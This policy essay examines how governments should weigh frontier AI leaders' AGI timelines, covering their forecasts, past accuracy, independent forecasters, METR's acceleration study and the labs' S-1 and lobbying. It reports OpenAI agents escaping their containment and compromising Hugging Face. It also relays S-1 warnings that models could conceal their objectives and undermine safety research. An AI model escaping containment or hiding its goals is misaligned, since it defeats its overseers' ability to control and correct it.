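# Governing frontier AI companies whose leaders say AGI is a few years away

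## What are the AI companies predicting, and what do they mean by AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. A handful of companies are trying to build it, and during 2026 several of their leaders told governments and the public to expect it within about five years, with some saying one or two. The belief that AGI will probably come that soon is called short timelines. A government needs to know what the companies are predicting before it can decide how to respond, but the companies do not all mean the same thing by AGI.

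People in the field call these companies frontier labs because they train the most capable AI models. (A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot.) OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic makes Claude, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Google DeepMind makes Gemini. It also built AlphaGo, which beat the world's leading Go player in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis ran the lab until August 2026, when he became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, the news agency ANI reported in *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads the lab. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, and Meta, which owns Facebook, also trains frontier models.

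### What each lab means by AGI

OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A system could meet that definition and still be poor at tasks nobody pays for. Because the definition covers only "most" such work, the system could also be unable to do some jobs at all.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so high scores on narrow tests do not qualify. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes the "Einstein Test" he has proposed, which is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity for itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Most people in well-paid jobs could not pass this test.

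Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also called it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a great many copies of a model running at once, each as able as a brilliant person. His wording has varied. In January 2025 he spoke of AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. At an event in Paris the same year, he described a model that could do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate, across many fields.

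Musk's definition of AGI is the shortest. In 2024, he defined it as "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it by 2025 or 2026 (Tangermann, *Smarter Than Elon*).

One attempt at a neutral definition comes from a World Economic Forum council on AGI. Its working definition, which covers only digital tasks, is a system that can handle work requiring human-like cognition in a range of settings. Benjamin Larsen, who leads the council, described current AI as "jagged" in a World Economic Forum podcast, meaning that it is superhuman at some things and oddly weak at others, such as remembering a conversation from five minutes ago. Larsen expects AGI to arrive gradually. If he is right, people will still disagree about whether it has arrived well after the systems have begun to matter.

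Two further terms describe what might come next. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, although some writers set the bar higher. Fortune (2026), for example, described it as AI smarter than all humans combined. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. At Davos, Amodei said he thinks a company would do this by building models that are good at coding and AI research, using them to build the next generation more quickly, and then handing the job to that generation. He added that AI could not easily speed up chip manufacturing or model training. Hassabis was unsure whether the process could work without any human involvement.

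The very short forecasts depend heavily on this loop. It is also the idea behind the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself faster than humans can understand or control.

### What the leaders have forecast

Amodei and Hassabis spoke together at Davos in January 2026. The moderator asked Amodei whether he stood by his earlier prediction of 2026 or 2027, and he said it would not turn out to be far wrong. He said some of his engineers had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote, and he thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job. He found the timing of the rest harder to predict, but very hard to imagine taking longer than a few years.

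Hassabis kept to his forecast from a year before, a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because somebody can check the output, whereas in much of natural science you have to run an experiment to find out whether the answer is right. He also thought that one or two ingredients might be missing, above all the ability to come up with a new question or theory. Musk, speaking at the same Davos meeting, made a bolder forecast than either of them, according to ForkLog's *Musk Predicts Optimus Launch and AGI Emergence by 2026*.

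On June 17, heads of government heard the forecasts directly at a working lunch on AI during the G7 summit in France. President Trump attended with three members of his cabinet. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were there, along with executives from Meta and the smaller developers Mistral and Cohere. According to Roch Valley Radio, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all told the leaders to act fast, but gave different timetables.

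By the autumn, the predicted dates had moved closer. Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal in October that he was "updating nearer and nearer". Altman gave no date, but his language grew stronger. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported that in early December he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. A few days later, he said on a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Newsweek's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026).

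| Who | When and where | Milestone | Stated probability | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | By January 2026 | Human-level AGI | None | Already starting to pass it | Fortune |
| Altman | June 2026, G7 | "Systems with astonishing power" | None ("I expect") | One or two years: mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Roch Valley Radio |
| Altman | December 2026, podcast | The singularity | None | None ("on the eve") | Sanders |
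| Amodei | January 2026, Davos | Everything a human can do, at Nobel level, across many fields | None | Not far off 2026–27; a few years at most | World Economic Forum |
| Amodei | June 2026, essay | Powerful AI | "Likely", if scaling laws hold | One or two years: 2027 to 2028 | Amodei |
| Amodei | June 2026, G7 | Models better than humans at everything | None | One to two years: mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Roch Valley Radio |
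| Hassabis | January 2026, Davos | All human cognitive capabilities | 50% | End of the decade | World Economic Forum |
| Hassabis | June 2026, G7 | AGI | None | Three to five years: 2029 to 2031 | Roch Valley Radio |
| Hassabis | October 2026, Wall Street Journal | The full range of human cognitive abilities | None | Two to three years: 2028 or 2029 | Kanchwala |
| Musk | January 2026, Davos | AI smarter than any human | None ("might" in 2026) | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | ForkLog |
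| Musk | January 2026, Davos | AI smarter than all of humanity | None | 2030 or 2031 | ForkLog |

Only one of these eleven forecasts gives a numerical probability, so it is difficult to say how much anyone has changed his mind. Hassabis seems to have moved his forecast a good deal earlier. According to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he thought AGI within five years very likely in April, then gave a window of three to five years in June and two to three years in October. But his January forecast of an even chance by 2030 is a different kind of statement from a window of 2028 to 2029. If the October window is his central guess, that guess has moved a year or two earlier since January, but if it is the earliest date he finds plausible, his forecast may hardly have changed. Kanchwala also noted that outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures.

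Models have become more capable as developers have used more computing power to train them, a pattern known as scaling laws. Amodei wrote in his essay that powerful AI is likely if this pattern continues for another year or two, a condition that headlines tend to omit. He thinks it will continue, based on more than a decade of evidence, but someone who expects the pattern to break could accept his reasoning and reject his date.

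Altman's forecasts are the hardest to pin down. Nobody could say in mid-2028 whether OpenAI had or had not built "systems with astonishing power".

### A disagreement about dates, or about words?

In January 2026 Altman was saying that the industry was already beginning to slip past human-level AGI, while Hassabis was giving even odds of AGI by 2030. Taken as dates, these are about four years apart, which would suggest that one of the two men was badly wrong about the state of the technology.

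But a model could do most of what programmers, analysts and office staff do for a living without ever having come up with an important new theory. It would be AGI, or nearly, by OpenAI's definition, but not by Hassabis's, and it would fail the Einstein Test. Altman and Hassabis could agree about everything this model can and can't do and still date the arrival of AGI years apart. A similar difference over timing appeared in the autumn. In September, Axios reported, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, were openly invoking AGI's arrival. A month later Hassabis still put it two to three years away.

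Definitions do not explain much of the gap between Hassabis and Amodei. At the G7, Amodei predicted his milestone in one to two years, compared with Hassabis's three to five, even though Amodei's milestone is on its face at least as demanding as OpenAI's and probably more so. The two disagree about how fast AI can speed up AI research and whether the models still lack something important. Evidence could settle those questions but not what "AGI" ought to mean, which is one reason the term would make an awkward trigger for a law.

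### What the models could do by late 2026

Recent advances in AI models make these forecasts harder to dismiss. Amodei wrote in June that in four years AI had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. By then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a frontier model could be a serious cybersecurity risk. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work, and announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Two days after that announcement, it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. Around the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption.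 According to the Chinese portal 凤凰网, in *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), the findings posed no immediate, across-the-board threat. In response, the National Security Agency still called for a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and eight technology companies brought their deadlines forward to the first half of 2027.

Most of this fits what Hassabis said in January about where progress would come first, since people can check a proof or run code, and humans had already posed the Millennium Prize problem. Someone who agrees with him that AGI still needs some missing ingredients can therefore still think so. But this evidence makes it much harder to maintain that AGI is distant and that governments can leave it for later. Control of the systems has also lagged behind their abilities. In the summer, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own)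 escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development.

### The forecaster is also the builder

The lab leaders are asking governments to regulate frontier AI. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a proposal for doing so within five weeks in June and July 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found their prescriptions remarkably similar. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) reports that Altman urged the G7 not to "cede responsibilities" to AI companies. In December he said he was not especially confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and wanted limits on its speed and extent. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) reports that Amodei said at Davos he would prefer Hassabis's slower timeline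 to his own because it "would be better for the world".

The company leaders making these forecasts may be sincere, but they are still an awkward source of advice for governments. They are building AGI themselves, so their dates partly reflect their own plans. They are also selling it, and customers and investors will pay more for a product they think is about to transform the economy. Any new rules would also bind their companies, which gives them reasons to favor some rules over others.

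These interests can bias the companies' forecasts in different directions. A seller gains if AGI sounds close. A company facing regulation may gain if the danger sounds remote, or if it sounds near enough to justify rules that the company can meet and its smaller rivals can't. A minister therefore can't correct for the bias by adding a few years to the labs' forecasts. But a minister can't ignore the labs either, because much of the best evidence concerns models that nobody outside the companies has used. For example, the US government learned of weaknesses in its encryption, found by unreleased models, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to tell it.

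## How far should a government trust these forecasts?

People with a stake in a forecast can still forecast well. A government can test this by comparing their earlier predictions with what happened. Lab leaders have made only a few predictions that name both a date and an outcome an outsider could check.

### Forecasts that have come due

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean 90% of all the code produced. The deadline for the 90% forecast was therefore September 2025, and the deadline for the second was March 2026.

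Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was wrong for the software industry as a whole. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported that businesses were using more AI-generated code but that the transformation he had predicted had not arrived. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), by the AI safety group Redwood Research, considered a more generous reading, that he meant only Anthropic's code. Amodei had by then suggested to Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that AI was already writing 90% of Anthropic's code, but Redwood Research concluded that this probably wasn't true either.

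A few months later it was true of Anthropic, at least by the company's own account. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding tool Claude Code, had not written or edited any code by hand for more than two months. He said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the code across the rest of Anthropic. This was within the twelve months Amodei had forecast, but only for a company that makes the tool.

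Amodei did not specify whose code he meant or how to measure it. Line counts, the natural reading of "90% of the code", are a poor measure of work, because a short script can print thousands of lines and an engineer may do much of the work by deciding what to build and checking the result, without typing any code. His forecast was wrong for the whole industry, which is what a government worried about jobs should look at. It was off by a few months for Anthropic's own code, which is a better guide for a government worried about recursive self-improvement. His harder forecast from Davos, about AI doing most or all of a software engineer's job, can be judged by January 2027.

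Musk did worse, having said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, marks this "mostly false" but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. By the Davos meeting in January 2026, he had pushed his date back by about a year.

Altman is harder to grade because he hedges. In a January 2025 essay, *Reflections*, he wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Coding agents did spread quickly in 2025, but because he wrote "may", he would not have been wrong if they hadn't. His most checkable forecast was really a plan, announced in October 2025, for OpenAI to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says it met the first goal on time, but it both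 set the goal and judged the result, and there is no agreed test for what counts as an intern. It would still be a mistake to dismiss the result, because OpenAI named the month almost a year ahead.

In the same collection of forecasts, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but an OpenAI model solved one in September 2026, about nine months after the deadline.

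These forecasts are few and not a random sample, so their average delay would be a poor guide to the next one. But several of them were wrong about timing by months rather than decades. An official who checked Amodei's coding forecast in September 2025, found it false and stopped paying attention would have missed what happened at Anthropic that winter.

### Forecasters who sell no models

The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. It publishes dated forecasts and explains each revision. The group wants governments and companies to slow frontier development, but it doesn't have an AI model to sell.

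Its best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that something will have happened. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other single year and still put most of the probability later, because there are many later years. But many readers took the title as the group's forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

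The group avoids the term AGI in its detailed forecasts and uses narrower milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human research team in the world without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a demanding version of AGI.

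| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Corrections to the group's model |
| First quarter of 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | May 2027 | Later in 2027 | Evidence from inside Anthropic |

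Both men now give an earlier date for the milestone in the last row than they gave in the spring for the easier milestone above it.

The December 2025 revision had instead moved the forecast later. The group's model starts from the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of coding task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters extend the trend and adjust it for factors such as growth in computing power and AI's own contribution to research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compared its results with those of the earlier model behind *AI 2027*. On typical settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than an Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

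The forecast moved by those five years mainly because the forecasters had found mistakes in it. About two of the years came from correcting the estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could fully automate coding. The old model left out that research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, and it contained a bug. Expecting slower growth in computing power and staff added a year, as did allowing for the computing power that experiments need. Other changes to the inputs made up the rest. Only about seven months of the whole shift came from progress being slower than the group had expected.

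Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians about a year and a half earlier. New models had kept improving quickly, and METR had revised its measurements. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that the time horizon was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now estimated four months, and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo also made a judgment call to lower his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

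In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating the date, using AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar answers. The group took some comfort from this, but acknowledged that its forecasters had chosen the inputs themselves and might have leaned towards the answers they already believed. Its medians moved only slightly. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo that summer, Rodriguez and Cox give his median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028.

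The AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70–90%. Contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, public attention to AI had grown much less, as measured by the survey the group was using, and the labs' security was weaker. This is a good record for a technology forecast, though the scenario still overestimated the pace of progress.

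### The November revision

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It looked at internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

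Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the individual medians. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

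The speed-up could have causes other than help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with them. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the main explanation, but Tadepalli notes that it did not do the same for the computing power used for experiments. If that had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. A company whose researchers were becoming more productive would also have good reason to give them more computing power, so the two effects are likely to occur together.

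Tadepalli's other main objection is about whether progress in AI research will carry over to other fields. People who expect AGI to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that this will quickly produce systems that can outdo experts in fields where data is scarce and success is hard to measure. METR studied only AI research, so its findings have little bearing on this. I think this is the better of the two objections, because even a perfect measurement of Anthropic's progress would not answer it.

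Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts in the right direction but too far, and puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it fails when 2027 passes without incident. Governments can use that advice without settling whose forecast is right. In under a year, the project's forecasts moved several years later and then several years earlier, so a law written around any one of its medians would soon have been out of date.

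### What other experts expect

The AI Futures Project is one small group whose members know each other's arguments well. A 2023 survey asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, and the median answer was 2047. The median answer for when all human occupations would become fully automatable was 2116.

Those two answers are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do the tasks that make up any job, so a gap of 69 years suggests that many respondents had not thought the question through. The AI Futures Project notes that answers also changed a good deal depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in which year it would reach a given probability. The survey is also three years old. It is reasonable evidence that AI researchers outside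 the labs used to expect AGI much later than the labs did, but weak evidence about when AGI will come.

Forecasting sites give much earlier dates. In December 2025, a combined estimate from Metaculus and Manifold, where members of the public forecast events, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Hassabis gave almost the same estimate at Davos a few weeks later.

Forecasters outside the labs have also predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions about 2025 and discussed why they had overshot. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make the more aggressive predictions about benchmarks. The review's author did not think forecasters as a whole should change their minds much because of this. Then in 2026 the AI Futures Project's model predicted slower progress than occurred. Adding a standard delay to every short-timeline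 forecast would therefore have made forecasts more accurate in 2025 but less accurate in 2026.

### What the leaders can see

The best reason to listen to the lab leaders is that they have more information than other forecasters. They know how unreleased models perform, whether the next training run is going well and how much work their staff have handed to AI. Mowshowitz asks why anyone needed to hear from three people at METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. On this view, the labs had been telling the truth for months and outsiders discounted it too heavily.

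The companies' commercial interest in short timelines extends to hiring, since a talented researcher would rather join a company that is about to build AGI than one that is twenty years away. A selection effect can also skew the forecasts without any dishonesty, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to start or join an AI lab.

Insiders can also misjudge what they see. Anthropic has informally asked employees how many times faster they work with its newest model, letting them answer with an emoji, and by October 2026 the reported figure had reached twelve times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. OpenAI researchers, asked about a similar trade, estimated that the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's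 headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. This probably understates AI's total effect, because the comparison was with an older model rather than no AI, but it is still far below twelve, and both figures come from people who use the technology every day.

### How much is an announcement worth?

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. A costly signal is a statement or action that people would lose a lot by faking, so fewer would try.

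Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose a minister starts by thinking there is a 20% chance of AGI within three years. A lab leader then announces that it is coming. The minister thinks the leader would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true, and with probability 0.6 if it were false, because the announcement is good for business either way. The new probability is:

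(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%

Now suppose the leader does something costly. Even a leader who is right might not be willing to pay the price, so the probability falls to 0.6 if AGI is coming, but it falls much further, to 0.15, if it isn't:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 50%

These numbers are invented. The result depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for the announcement and 4 for the costly act. How confident the leader sounds matters only if a leader who was wrong would sound less confident.

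By the same calculation, the minister's estimate should have dropped from 20% to about 6% if the leader in the first case had made no announcement. When almost everyone who could make a claim does make it, its absence is much stronger evidence than its presence. The AI Futures Project treats lab researchers' predictions similarly. It gives them limited weight, but observes that if nobody at the AI companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to think one wasn't coming.

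Altman, Amodei and Hassabis do not make their forecasts independently. They compete for the same investors and staff, and they read each other's interviews. If three leaders made the first kind of announcement independently, the minister's estimate would rise to about 46%, but it should rise less when these three agree. When all three told the G7 to act fast, the G7 learned more than it would have from one of them, but much less than three times as much.

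### Which statements were costly?

Company leaders risk very little by making most of these forecasts. A dated prediction does put their reputation at risk, and Amodei deserves some credit for giving numbers while Altman offers qualitative descriptions. But the penalty for being wrong seems small. Ten months after his coding forecast, Amodei made another forecast at Davos. It is also hard to see a company's call for regulation as a sacrifice when the rules might hurt its smaller rivals more.

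Kokotajlo risked millions of dollars of equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him. This is strong evidence that he was sincere about his safety concerns. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, since sincere people can be wrong, and his group's own model has been wrong in both directions. OpenAI also made a sacrifice when it paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped in the summer, but that decision mainly concerned the dangers of systems that already existed.

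If a lab leader ever told investors that AGI had slipped by five years, governments should take it seriously, because saying so would hurt the lab financially. But evidence that governments can check is more useful than a forecast of either earlier or later AGI. When Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in encryption, government experts could examine the mathematics, regardless of what the companies had to gain.

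Anthropic's decision to let METR in comes closest to a statement about the speed of progress itself that is risky to fake, because a company that had been exaggerating would have had more to fear from outside researchers reading its internal data. But Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a good reason if AI research really is accelerating, but the redactions leave governments relying on METR's judgment of evidence they haven't seen.

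## How do the companies use their own forecasts?

AI companies use their forecasts to raise money and to lobby governments. Both activities produce documents, so researchers can compare what a company tells investors with what it tells officials and the public.

### Raising money

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that a US company must submit before it first sells shares to the public. Its main part is the prospectus, where the company tells investors about its business and risks.

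According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, but had committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing power. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue. They make sense only if revenue grows enormously, and an investor who expects powerful AI within a year or two has a reason to think it will.

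Mowshowitz says the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this, yet Amodei wants governments to slow it down. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone, and Mowshowitz thinks this is Anthropic's position. On his reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but wants its other proposals for slowing development to bind the whole industry.

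Anthropic also warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes more specific warnings. Anthropic's models increasingly do its safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work or the training of later models. Models have become better at concealing their objectives, and the company may become worse at measuring whether they behave as intended. The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

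The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The length is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks AI is, because the quantum computer maker Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and few people consider quantum computers a threat to humanity.

A prospectus also describes danger from an investor's point of view. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business". *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus, written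 for the public.

### What securities law does to a forecast

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives publicly traded US companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong. Investors generally cannot win a private lawsuit over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and attached meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. This safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, so it does not cover a forecast in Anthropic's prospectus.

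The Securities Act of 1933 also holds registration statements to a stricter standard than the law applies to most corporate speech. Buyers can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in one without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic would still have some defenses. Courts may find that specific warnings next to a forecast kept it from misleading anyone. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the opinion's basis.

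These rules encourage lawyers to write "could" instead of "will", to avoid dates and to list every danger they can think of. If a company leaves out a risk that later materializes, its investors may sue. If it includes a risk that never materializes, it loses very little. Warning investors is therefore the cautious choice for a company about to sell shares, which makes the warning about existential risk weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes than it first appears. The State of AI, a news and commentary site, sees the filing as more of a turning point. It argues that talk of risk was an easy way for Anthropic to stand out from competitors until it had to repeat it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. That would be a good argument if including the warning were riskier than leaving it out.

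### Lobbying the White House

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for advice on a national AI action plan. Anthropic and OpenAI both replied in March. Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and would arrive during the Trump administration. OpenAI (2025) gave no date but wrote that the US industry was approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake it by 2030.

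From similar premises, the companies drew up different lists of requests:

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Override state rules on frontier model security for companies that join a federal partnership | No request |
| Federal testing | Voluntary | Build the government's capacity to test; require tests if evidence shows critical national security risks |
| Chip exports | Keep strict controls on China; put more countries in the top tier and lift limits on how much computing power they can buy | Restrict the H20, a chip made for sale to China; tighten rules on smaller orders elsewhere; fund enforcement |
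| Electricity | More transmission lines, faster permits, tax credits and loans | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027; faster permits |
| Copyright | Protect the right to train models on copyrighted work | No request |
| Government use of AI | Faster security approval; custom models for national security | AI assistance wherever federal staff process text, images, audio or video |

The forecast makes all these requests more urgent, but each one also depends on an assumption about the main danger. The government should restrict chips and build power stations if the main danger is that China gets to AGI first, and test models if the main danger is that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic made both arguments. OpenAI made the first and added that state laws would slow down American companies but not Chinese ones. It cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had already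 introduced that year. It proposed pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

An official reading such a list could ask whether the company would want each item even if AGI were twenty years away. OpenAI would still want permission to train on copyrighted books, and it told the White House that without such access the race for AI was "effectively over". OpenAI and Anthropic would both still want cheaper electricity and more government customers. These requests are therefore almost no evidence of whether the companies believe their own forecasts. Anthropic's suggestion that the government might require "developers like Anthropic" to test their models is harder to explain as ordinary self-interest. But Anthropic made the requirement conditional on evidence that the government could not yet gather.

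Just Security, a law and policy site, reviewed submissions from industry and civil society and found that energy, pre-emption and export controls were common themes. When the final plan came out, Anthropic said many of the plan's recommendations reflected what the company had asked for, though it still wanted stricter export controls and rules on transparency.

### The leaked draft

In October 2026, someone leaked to the press a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would have overridden state law, which Anthropic had not asked for in 2025. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company, long seen as the safety-minded lab, was now on the defensive. One critic was "viscerally angry", and safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc (2026)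 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published policy framework into legislative language because policymakers had wanted to see what it would look like. He said it left out some measures that Anthropic would like to become law, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing were too new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that nobody circulates a bill containing everything they want, but argued that a company does circulate what it is asking for. He thought Anthropic was asking for a compromise that he would have rejected even on better terms.

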